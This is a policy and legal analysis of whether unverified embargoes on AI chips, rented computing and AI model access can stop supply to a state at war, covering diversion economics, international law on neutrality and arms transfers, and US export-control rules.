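# Unverified embargoes on AI chips and model access against a state at war

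## What an unverified embargo is and when it counts as working

An embargo is a ban on supplying a named target with listed goods or services. Governments have long used embargoes to keep weapons from states and armed groups in conflict. *Arms embargoes*, an archive kept by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), includes legally binding embargoes and ones that are only political commitments. One body may embargo a target that another does not. For example, SIPRI lists Russia, a belligerent (a state that is a party to an armed conflict), as a target of the European Union but not of the United Nations.

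Since October 2022 the United States has similarly restricted exports of AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are built to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. A government could extend similar bans to rented computing power or the use of AI models. The question is whether such an embargo can stop supply to a state at war when nobody independently checks what happens after the sale.

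Verification, monitoring and enforcement are separate activities. Verification means getting information that shows with high confidence whether someone has broken a restriction, a definition close to the one in Avellar and Grunewald (2026), *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Monitoring is the continuing collection of the information that verification relies on, for example through inspections or customs records. Enforcement is stopping or punishing a breach once it is known. An inspector who finds an empty rack where 500 chips should be has verified a breach, but no one has yet stopped or punished the reseller who moved them. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that verification cannot substitute for enforcement. Verification also does little against a supplier who sells openly to the target. *Mechanisms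 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore concentrates on covert violations and leaves enforcement aside.

An unverified embargo relies on suppliers' declarations and paperwork, with no independent check after the sale. In the arms trade, the main document is the end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will hold the goods. Michael Brzoska, a specialist on arms embargoes, judged in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that most false certificates probably go unnoticed, because very few governments other than the United States check them. Chip controls have a similar gap. They depend on someone being able to confirm the end user and end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep barred parties from renting equivalent computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves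 provide none of these abilities.

US practice is not entirely unverified, since BIS makes some checks. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG 2026) describes pre-license checks, which establish that a buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications. But BIS makes few of them. Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, put the total at about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods, with one officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and think it likely that very few of the routine checks concern AI chips. The inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) found that BIS needs to strengthen its end-use checks to identify and prevent restricted shipments to those two countries. For AI chips, then, the US system is close to an unverified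 embargo in practice, even though the law provides for verification.

### What a supplier can withhold

A supplier can deny a belligerent chips, rented computing or access to models, and keeps a different degree of control over each.

Anyone who buys a chip can resell it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, but many pass through server builders, or through a few large distributors and then a wide network of small resellers. Diversion is the movement of goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, and Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for it unless they had "knowledge" of the reseller's intentions. But US rules require exporters to inquire when a deal looks suspicious, and forbid them to avoid finding out. Nvidia keeps some leverage after a sale. In The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, it said that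 it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which makes them harder to keep running but does not recover them.

With rented computing, or remote access, the customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The provider keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off at any time. But it may not know what the customer is computing or who the customer is, since a front company can sign the contract. The customer can also move to a provider that the embargo does not bind, or to one that got its chips through diversion.

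Model access means use of an AI model that runs on its provider's machines. Every request passes through those machines, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. As with chips, the weak point is establishing who the customer is. Providers don't have this control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, just as Nvidia cannot recall a chip.

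Because of these differences, verifying an embargo on chips requires locating physical objects, often in a foreign country whose government may not help. For services, the provider already has the usage records, but verifiers still need to find out who is behind the account.

### Three standards of success

Leakage is the share of the embargoed supply that still reaches the target. If a belligerent would have bought 10,000 chips and gets 4,000, leakage is 40 percent. People who disagree about whether embargoes work are often applying different standards to the same leakage:

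- **Supply stops.** Leakage is zero, or so low that the target cannot use what it gets.
- **Supply falls or is delayed.** The target gets less than it would have, or gets it later.
- **Supply costs more.** The target may get everything it wants, but pays extra in money, effort or quality.

LeBrun (2017) wrote in *Do UN arms embargoes 'work'?* that embargoes are bound to be judged failures if success means eliminating all new illicit flows, though in some contexts they clearly raise the cost of certain weapons, such as larger conventional systems. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002) set a stricter standard in *Sanctions Sans Commitment*, which is that an embargo should raise the cost of arms to "prohibitive levels". This demands more than a rise in cost, since a truly prohibitive price would also reduce supply.

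An embargo can fail by one standard and pass by another. In a hypothetical case, a state at war plans to buy 10,000 AI chips this year at $30,000 each, for $300 million. After an embargo takes effect, smugglers deliver all 10,000 chips on time but charge $60,000 each. The embargo fails the standards of stopping supply and of reducing or delaying it, but passes the cost standard because the state has paid an extra $300 million.

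Now suppose the belligerent cannot spend more than the original $300 million. At the smugglers' price it gets 5,000 chips, so leakage is 50 percent and the same embargo also meets the standard of reducing supply. Only the buyer's budget has changed. A higher price does not stop a buyer who can pay it, and a government at war can often move money from other purposes to those it considers urgent.

All three standards concern the flow of goods, not whether the target changes its conduct, for instance by ending the war. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, 2007) argues for assessing the flow of goods and the target's conduct separately, because an embargo can reduce arms flows without changing the target's policy. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska, 2008) also measured whether the governments that imposed an embargo were satisfied with it. Their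 satisfaction is weak evidence about supply, since a government may want an embargo mainly to signal disapproval.

### The central argument

The case against relying on an unverified embargo has five premises:

1. Supply stops only if the embargo binds every capable supplier and every one of them takes part.
2. Sellers and intermediaries profit from breaches.
3. Without verification, most breaches go unseen.
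4. Penalties do not deter breaches that go unseen.
5. What gets through is enough to matter.

Under partial abstention, some capable suppliers stop selling to the target and others do not, so supply can continue without anyone breaking a rule. Better verification would not help in that case. The premises about profit, detection and deterrence concern a different route, leakage from suppliers whom the embargo does bind. The argument also needs the claim about quantity, because the other premises show only that some chips or services will reach the belligerent, which almost any defender of embargoes would concede.

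None of the five is obviously true. Profit, for example, tempts some sellers more than others. BIS's *Penalties* explains that BIS can deny a violator its export privileges, and a large exporter would lose far more from losing them than it could gain from one forbidden sale. A small reseller set up for a single deal has little to lose.

The premise about unseen breaches is hard to test because the only evidence comes from breaches that somebody saw. UN expert panels have documented many violations of arms embargoes, but Brzoska pointed out that they could not say whether they had found most of them or only a small fraction. Researchers who study smuggled chips have the same problem, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the documented cases as a likely undercount. Late discovery is another problem. *5G CATS* (2026) describes recent chip cases in which investigators reconstructed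 the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. That may be soon enough to convict a smuggler but too late to affect a war in which the chips have been running all along.

Unverified rules can still deter some violations, because a potential violator does not know the chance of being caught. UNIDIR's 2003 handbook argues that this uncertainty deters to some degree even when verification is imperfect. The chip market offers some support, since The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding restricted Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of US sanctions. But the same report describes strong demand from such companies, so fear of exposure seems to have changed who owns the hardware more than whether anybody buys it.

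How much a leak matters depends on what the belligerent can do with what it gets. During the US Senate's hearings on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the US arms control negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that test, an embargo can work despite small breaches that are discovered slowly, but it fails if a breach large enough to affect the fighting is discovered only after the fighting is over.

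### When diversion pays

The link between detection and deterrence has a simple form, which comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh gains against expected costs, and Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, expressed the expected punishment as its probability times its size. Applied to an embargo, diversion pays when

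extra profit > chance of detection × penalty.

The extra profit is what the seller earns beyond what a lawful sale would bring. Suppose a reseller can make an extra $1 million by diverting a shipment but faces a $5 million penalty if the authorities find out.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Net gain from diverting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| 5% | $250,000 | $750,000 |
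| 20% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,500,000 | −$1,500,000 |

The break-even chance of detection is the extra profit divided by the penalty, here 20 percent. Below it, a reseller who cares only about money diverts the chips. A government can respond by raising the penalty, but it would have to exceed $20 million if the chance of detection is 5 percent, and $100 million if it is 1 percent. Few small resellers could pay such sums, so part of the penalty would not deter them. If the authorities also confiscate the extra profit, the break-even chance drops to about 17 percent.

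US law caps the civil penalty at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* reports that there was no adjustment this year, so these 2025 figures still apply. For anything as expensive as an AI server, the cap is therefore twice the transaction's value.

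Real prices give a rough idea of the detection rate this would require. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) puts the US list price at around $550,000, which leaves an extra profit of about $450,000 before freight, bribes and middlemen. If the penalty is twice the sale price, or $2 million, diversion pays unless the chance of detection is above 22.5 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* gives a wider gap for a B300 system, nearly $400,000 against more than $1.1 million, which raises the break-even chance to about 32 percent.

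These figures assume that BIS imposes the maximum penalty, which it usually does not. Mondaq's *Export enforcement update* calls the $252.5 million penalty on the equipment maker Applied Materials uncommon because it was the maximum, twice the value of the transactions. If BIS imposes half the maximum, the required chance of detection rises from 22.5 percent to 45 percent. Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the maximum to four times the transaction value. If BIS imposed that full amount, the required chance of detection would fall to about 11 percent.

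Violators also face criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Prison probably deters some people whom a fine would not. It is hard to give prison a dollar value in the formula, and that value must still be multiplied by the chance of being imprisoned.

That chance depends on punishment as well as discovery. Suppose inspectors find half of all diversions, but prosecutors can punish the culprit in only one of every ten cases found, because the other culprits are abroad or have dissolved their companies. The effective chance is then 5 percent, and the reseller in the table's example is again $750,000 better off by diverting.

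Tighter enforcement can also make smuggling more profitable. The Next Web attributes the rise in the Chinese price, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million, partly to an arrest and tighter enforcement, along with heavy demand. At the earlier price, a smuggler who paid the US list price would have made almost no profit. The rise counts as a success by the cost standard, but it also increases the reward for anyone who can still deliver.

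The formula applies best to private resellers, freight companies and people who rent computing for others, and poorly to the belligerent, which pays no US fine and may not mind exposure. UNIDIR's handbook concedes that verification can do little to deter a party willing to bear the consequences. The belligerent can also change the calculation for everyone else by paying more. In the table's example, a 20 percent chance of detection is just enough to remove the reseller's gain. If the buyer adds $500,000 to the price, diversion is profitable again unless the chance of detection exceeds 30 percent.

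## When international law obliges states to stop supplying

No general rule of international law forbids trade with a country because it is at war. If a state has a duty to stop supplying a belligerent, the duty comes from a UN Security Council decision, from treaties on arms transfers or neutrality, or from the law on genocide and the conduct of war. These rules bind governments directly, but they normally bind a chip distributor or cloud provider only through national law. A government that accepts such a duty must therefore still legislate to stop private sales.

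### Security Council embargoes

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against threats to the peace and acts of aggression. The Council can order measures short of force under Article 41, including a full or partial break in economic relations and communications. UN members must carry out such decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter duties priority over conflicting treaties.

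The Council can also call on members to stop deliveries without requiring them to. *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath 2024) calls this a voluntary embargo, as distinct from a mandatory one, which members must implement. The Council adopted a voluntary embargo against South Africa in 1963 and a mandatory one in 1977. The General Assembly cannot impose a binding embargo. Its June 2021 resolution for an embargo on Myanmar, on which China and Russia abstained, was non-binding, so a state that kept selling arms there broke no duty under it.

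A binding decision needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member at war can therefore veto an embargo on itself or an ally. Russia, for example, is under an EU arms embargo but can veto a UN one.

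Vorrath finds that the Council is not generally deadlocked over arms embargoes. At the end of 2022, nine binding embargoes were in force as part of sanctions regimes meant to resolve conflicts, and in October 2023 the Council extended another to the whole of Haiti. But the four she studied most closely (Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic) are mainly meant to keep weapons from armed groups, and they exempt supplies to government forces under certain conditions. They are weak evidence that the Council would agree to embargo a government fighting another state, especially a government with the money and allies to buy AI chips in large numbers.

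Even a binding embargo may not cover chips. Recent resolutions ban the supply of "arms and related materiel", usually without a list of goods. States generally take the phrase to include weapons, ammunition, parts and accessories, but Vorrath reports that it is unclear whether it covers dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. UN experts on Libya argued that importing such technology breaks the embargo if parties to the conflict are the main importers and use it for military purposes. By that reasoning, the embargo would cover chips bought for an army but might not cover chips bought by a commercial cloud company that later takes on the army as a customer.

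The Council could settle the matter by naming the goods. It has attached lists of banned technology to its measures against North Korea, and in 2019 it banned supplying Somalia with components for improvised explosive devices, which it listed in an annex. A similar annex could name AI chips above a given speed. Since Article 41 extends to communications, the Council could probably also order states to cut off remote access and model access. The embargoes Vorrath describes neither name AI chips nor order states to cut off such access. Many ban technical assistance related to military activities, which might cover an engineer setting up a model for an army but less obviously covers an ordinary paid account.

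### The Arms Trade Treaty

Article 6 of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty prohibits member states from making a transfer that would violate a Chapter VII measure, such as an arms embargo, or their other treaty obligations. It also prohibits a transfer if the state knows, when it authorises the deal, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains after it has considered ways to reduce the danger. Tang (2026) points out in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* that this leaves governments much discretion.

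The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, and their ammunition. It covers parts only when they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of the listed weapons. A guidance kit for a missile could meet that test, but a rack of AI chips for a data centre would not. The treaty has no category for dual-use goods, and it doesn't cover rented computing or model access. Its reach is also limited because the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

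### Neutrality

The law of neutrality governs relations between belligerents and the states that stay out of a war between them. Two conventions signed at The Hague in 1907 contain its main rules, Convention V for war on land and Convention XIII for war at sea. Four articles bear on supply:

- **Article 6 of Convention XIII** forbids a neutral state to supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". Tang argues that this applies to land warfare as well.
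- **Article 7 of both conventions** says that a neutral state need not prevent the export of arms, or of anything else useful to an army or fleet. Lawyers read this as an exception for private trade.
- **Article 8 of Convention V** says that a neutral state need not restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them.
- **Article 9 of Convention V** requires a neutral state to apply any restriction on these exports and communications impartially to both belligerents.

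A neutral state can let its companies sell AI chips to a belligerent, but if it bans sales to one side only, it may violate the impartiality rule in Article 9. The German lawyer Michael Bothe, whom Tang quotes, reads this rule as a ban on unjustified discrimination, which would allow some differences in treatment. A binding UN embargo avoids the conflict with Article 9 because duties under the UN Charter take priority.

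Switzerland stayed neutral in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) states that Swiss law does not allow new licences for war materiel exports to any of the countries involved. This goes further than Article 7 requires because it also stops private sales. In practice it mainly affected the United States, which took about a tenth of Swiss arms exports in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Ban Arms Exports to US During Iran War Over Neutrality*. Exporters could keep using existing licences because the government judged them irrelevant to the war. The law firm Walder Wyss (2026) explained that dual-use exports were still allowed in principle but faced closer scrutiny. AI chips sold as dual-use goods would therefore have faced a review rather than a ban.

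Swiss arms makers had already lost orders because the government would not let other countries pass Swiss-made equipment to Ukraine. In December 2025, lawmakers voted to allow exports to 25 mostly Western countries even when they are at war. Voters approved looser rules in a referendum in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *A little less neutral*, 2026), with about 55 percent in favour (Bettini, *In a Referendum, After About 200 Years of Neutrality*, 2026). If one of the 25 countries fights a state that is not on the list, selling to only one side will be hard to reconcile with Article 9.

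#### Strict and qualified neutrality

Lawyers disagree about whether a state outside a war may favour the victim of aggression. On the strict view, it must abstain from helping either side and remain impartial, no matter who started the war. On the qualified view, it may help the victim and discriminate against the aggressor when the aggression is clear, particularly if a veto has blocked the Security Council from acting. Others hold that neutrality is optional, so a state may decline it without joining the war.

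Coventry (2024), in *Neutrality and Inter-State Intelligence Sharing During International Armed Conflict*, defends qualified neutrality and calls strict neutrality a relic of the nineteenth century. The 1907 conventions date from a time when states could lawfully go to war, but the UN Charter now forbids aggression, which makes it harder to justify treating attacker and victim equally. Coventry also finds that states sharing intelligence with belligerents have rarely followed the strict rules.

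Tang, who defends the strict view, replies that the Charter bans the use of force but does not regulate help that falls short of force. States that armed Ukraine did not give a clear legal justification, so their conduct does not establish a new rule. Tang also objects that outside a few clear cases, each government would decide for itself who the aggressor was. But Tang accepts that states can probably take proportionate countermeasures against a country that violates a peremptory norm (a rule from which no state may depart). A one-sided chip embargo might therefore be lawful on either view.

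This dispute is mostly about what states may do, since qualified neutrality would permit an embargo on the aggressor without requiring one. Dietrich Schindler, who considers neutrality optional, holds that states must not assist an aggressor at all. That would create a duty to stop supplying it, but without a finding by the Security Council, a supplier could deny that its customer was the aggressor.

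#### Whether computing is war material

The Hague conventions do not define "war material". Tang proposes judging an item by its effect on the course of the war, whether or not it is tangible or lethal. Tang's examples include AI tools for aiming drones, planning logistics and analysing battlefield data. Tang relies on the phrase "of any kind whatever" and on the contraband lists that France and Britain issued in 1939–40. The French list covered equipment, machinery and even documents useful to enemy operations.

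The contraband lists are doubtful support for Tang's test because they named the goods belligerents would seize from trade with their enemies, including private trade that neutral states had no duty to stop. Tang also cites the Swiss definition of war materiel, but it covers equipment specifically designed or modified for combat and not generally used by civilians, which would exclude a standard AI chip. Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt reject a broad reading for malware, which they compare to communication rather than to a weapon. Tang's test is a reasonable proposal for modern warfare, but the evidence does not show that states have accepted it.

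Tang also reads "indirectly" broadly, so that a government can breach Article 6 by facilitating or approving a private company's supply. On this basis, Tang concludes that the United States probably violated neutrality law when it endorsed Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine about Russian malware. Export licences are a harder case, because Tang accepts that regulation alone does not make a state partial but suggests that knowingly allowing military sales might. If a licence counts as approval, a government that reviews chip exports takes a greater legal risk than one that does not.

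### Genocide and the laws of war

Some duties bind states whether or not there is an embargo, and whatever their view of neutrality. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires states to prevent genocide. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires states to respect the conventions and "ensure respect" for them, even in wars they take no part in.

The International Court of Justice considered both duties in *Nicaragua v. Germany*. In March 2024 Nicaragua asked it to order Germany to suspend military aid to Israel while the case was pending. The Court refused by fifteen votes to one. The Court's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024) sets out the facts it considered. Germany assessed the risk of serious crimes before granting each licence, and the value of its licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Only four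 licences since 7 October had been for "war weapons", the more tightly controlled of Germany's two categories.

The Court also refused Germany's request to drop the case, and reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to parties to an armed conflict. It did not rule that Germany's exports were lawful when it refused to act urgently, and its reminder did not ban such transfers. Judge Cleveland added that states must actively find out whether the weapons they supply might be used for violations. The one dissenter, Judge Al-Khasawneh, objected to the transfer of 3,000 anti-tank weapons for use against an enemy without tanks.

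The Court's reminder concerned arms, but the duty to prevent genocide is not limited to particular goods. A state that is aware of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have been, must use all means reasonably available to prevent it. This could include cutting off chips or model access that would help the perpetrators. Most wars do not involve a serious risk of genocide, so the duty to prevent it does not arise in them. The duty to ensure respect applies in every armed conflict, but Germany argued that it does not require a state to end all military support to a belligerent.

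It is even harder to hold a supplier state responsible for helping with a particular violation. Tang explains that on the mainstream view, the state must have known the act was illegal and intended to facilitate it, and its help must be causally linked to the violation. It would be difficult to trace an unlawful strike to one shipment of chips. A government that makes no checks after a sale will also seldom have that knowledge, although a duty to inquire like the one Cleveland describes would weaken ignorance as a defence.

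### The catch-all for military end use

Export controls normally require a company to get a licence if its product matches a description on a control list. A catch-all control also requires a licence for unlisted products because of their end use or end user.

The main international model for military end use comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to the WTO, which oversees global trade rules, the arrangement has 42 participating states and takes decisions by consensus. These are politically binding, so each state must put them into its own law. The text that participants adopted in 2003, included in a compilation by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), works as follows:

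1. The destination must be under a binding UN arms embargo, or under a regional one that binds the exporting state or that it has chosen to follow.
2. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted dual-use item is or may be for military end use, even in part, the exporter needs their authorisation.
3. If the exporter knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation.

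The catch-all widens the range of goods that an existing embargo affects, but it cannot create an embargo, and it requires a licence rather than imposing a ban. It also depends on what the authorities or the exporter know, so an exporter deceived by a front company has nothing to report.

The text defines military end use as use in conjunction with an item on the state's military list, but this is only a guide, and each state sets its own definition. Chips that process video to guide armed drones would probably qualify, while chips that run an army's payroll probably would not. A data centre that did both jobs should fall within the rule because of the words "in part".

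The position is less clear for AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explained in 2026 that a model may count as "software" or as "technology". Apart from specifically listed items, software is controlled if it has been "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" to reach the controlled level of performance. A model trained to recognise targets for a particular weapon might meet these tests, but a general-purpose chatbot usually would not. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, and this could include many open-weight models.

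A catch-all control can in principle cover an unlisted model going to a military user in an embargoed country. But Brockmann notes that countries interpret the criteria differently and that the transfers are nearly always intangible. Authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Model access is also hard to classify because the customer receives only the model's answers, which one government might treat as technical assistance and another might not count as an export.

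### Two test cases

Suppose there is no UN embargo. In one case, a private distributor in a neutral state sells 2,000 AI chips to a software company in a state at war, and the company uses them to train target-recognition models for the army. In another, the neutral state's own government runs a data centre and rents computing power to the same army, which uses it to search drone footage for targets.

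| Source of duty | Private chip sale | State-run data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | No duty to stop | No duty to stop |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Does not cover the chips | Does not cover the service |
| Neutrality | State need not stop the sale | Probable breach if computing is war material |
| Genocide and humanitarian law | Depends on the risk of violations and what the state knows or should know | Same test, but ignorance is harder to claim |
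| Wassenaar catch-all | Applies only with a relevant regional embargo | Unclear even with one |

The neutral government can lawfully allow the chip sale unless it has reason to expect serious violations. If the Security Council later imposed a standard arms embargo, the government would have to stop weapons sales at once, but whether the embargo covered the chips would still be arguable. The catch-all would then help only if the authorities or the distributor knew about the army's role.

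The data centre is the stronger case for a duty to stop, even though no goods cross a border. The state itself is the supplier, so it cannot rely on the exception for private trade. The computing is war material under Tang's test because it helps the army find targets. Tang also cites a 2005 German judgment on the Iraq War. The court considered whether Germany's support had a practical effect on military operations, and found that Germany had not done enough to keep its territory from being used for them.

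The government's best defence is Article 8, which allows belligerents to use even state-owned communications equipment. But the data centre differs from a telegraph cable because it does part of the army's work instead of just carrying its messages. Offering the same service to the other belligerent would satisfy the requirement of impartiality but would not cure a breach of Article 6, which forbids supply to either side.

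A breach would have limited consequences. The other belligerent could protest, bring a claim if a court had jurisdiction, or take countermeasures, but the Charter would not allow it to attack the neutral state merely for the breach. Tang acknowledges that no state has openly taken countermeasures over a violation of neutrality.

### Whether a binding rule helps

The case for a binding embargo is that it covers more suppliers and gives authorities grounds to seize goods and prosecute sellers. A UN embargo binds nearly every country, whereas an EU embargo binds only EU members and countries that choose to follow it. A UN embargo also triggers controls in national law, without which a private seller faces no penalty. For example, a Kenyan bill, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026*, provides for controls on unlisted items intended for military end use in countries under a UN embargo.

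Seizure has sometimes worked. Vorrath describes how local authorities and international naval forces repeatedly confiscated weapons being shipped to Somalia. She doubts that inspections at sea can curb violations for long, but finds that they can provide information about routes and the people involved. Sea inspections would do less against AI chips, which are valuable enough to send by air, and nothing against remote access.

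States also break binding embargoes. The United Arab Emirates and Jordan supplied one side in Libya while Turkey supplied the other, although the embargo bound all three. Most UN members do not report what they have done to implement embargoes, and the UN Security Council's sanctions committees rarely list anyone for violating one.

These failures show that a legal duty to stop supplying has to be enforced, but the duty may still reduce supply. Judging its effect would require knowing how much would have arrived under a voluntary embargo or none, and Vorrath finds little recent systematic evidence on the effect of UN arms embargoes. A binding rule can also help when the Security Council fails to act on a breach. In 2020, after the Council's sanctions committee could not agree about violations in Libya, the EU imposed its own sanctions on transport companies from Kazakhstan, Turkey and Jordan.

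When a Security Council veto protects a belligerent, there is no UN embargo to override the neutrality rules or activate the catch-all. Whether a company may sell the belligerent chips or computing then depends mostly on the supplying countries' national laws.

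## How far US export law reaches chips, rented computing and models

US law matters more than any other country's because US companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and US rules continue to apply to those chips abroad. BIS controls chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls did not cover rented computing until November 2026. No general rule covers access to AI models, although in June 2026 the government barred every foreign user from two models through a letter to one company.

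### How the rules follow a chip abroad

The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the end user or end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence to sell a chip to a Russian company. Sending goods through a third country does not avoid the rules. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign buyers.

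The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods that have never been in the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that even a product with no American parts can be covered if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if its maker used equipment designed in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips from American designs. A chip covered by the rule remains under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026).

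BIS has used this power against companies in allied countries. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for supplying Huawei and its affiliates with about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software. The penalty was half the value of the goods and a quarter of the legal maximum. Bosch reported the sales itself, but only after they had gone on for four years.

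A state at war might try to avoid American designs by developing its own chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. The November 2026 rule makes this harder. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip factories and packaging companies anywhere now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". The requirement also affects friendly countries such as Israel. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so the law firm expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

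### Country Group D:5

BIS applies its strictest chip controls to Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 23 members as of October 2023, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to any of them. The 2023 rules set a presumption of denial, so BIS refuses an application unless the applicant can show a good reason to grant it. Macau is not in the group but gets the same treatment.

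An exporter also needs a licence when the buyer is outside those countries but it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule therefore treats the Dubai subsidiary of a Russian company like its parent. Without it, a belligerent's companies could buy chips legally by opening an office abroad.

Being at war does not by itself put a country in Group D:5, which in 2023 included Cyprus and Zimbabwe but neither Ukraine nor Israel. If a country outside the group went to war, the D:5 rules would not apply to it until the US government added it to the group. Exports to some other countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, also needed licences under the 2023 rules, but BIS presumed approval.

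A licence requirement lets the government approve sales, so an embargo that works through licences is only as strict as the government's current licensing policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200. BIS now considers licence applications for these exports case by case. Applicants must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers.

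### What a seller has to know

Some controls depend only on where the chip is going. Others, known as end-use controls, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

Suppose an American server builder sells 800 chips to a distributor in Japan. The distributor sells them to a local company, which ships them to Russia without a licence. The local company has broken the rules because of the destination, regardless of how it intended to use the chips. Whether the server builder is liable depends on what it knew or had reason to know when it sold them. If the distributor had no data centre customers and asked for the serial numbers to be removed, the builder would struggle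 to claim ignorance. If the order looked normal, the builder would probably not be liable.

The regulations also forbid companies to service goods that they know were exported illegally, so a chip supplier that later learns of a diversion must stop supporting the hardware. BIS has published a list of aircraft covered by this rule. When it removed eight planes of the Belarusian airline Belavia from the list in September 2025, companies could again maintain and repair them.

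Under the November 2026 rule, companies that supply foreign data centres must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers. Lawyers differ on what happens if the data centre cannot or will not answer. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, while National Law Review describes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On both readings, an exporter can no longer rely on the data centre's silence. But the information comes from the data centre, so a front company that deceives the data centre will usually deceive the exporter too.

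### From chips to rented computing

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law did not treat renting out a computer as an export. BIS took this position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that the industry widely relied on them.

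This left a gap in the chip controls, because a company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited chip exports worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the rule was gone, no US export control would restrict cloud computing, and that anyone who had obtained chips lawfully could use them to develop AI for a Chinese customer.

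The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created doubt even about sales of the chips themselves. According to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours stronger controls, it was unclear for about a year whether exporters needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. The Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. FDD traces the requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule, but the regulations had included a test based on where a buyer's parent company is headquartered since 2023, and the doubt was about whether that test still applied. The department let buyers keep using chips already bought without a licence, though the number of those chips is unknown.

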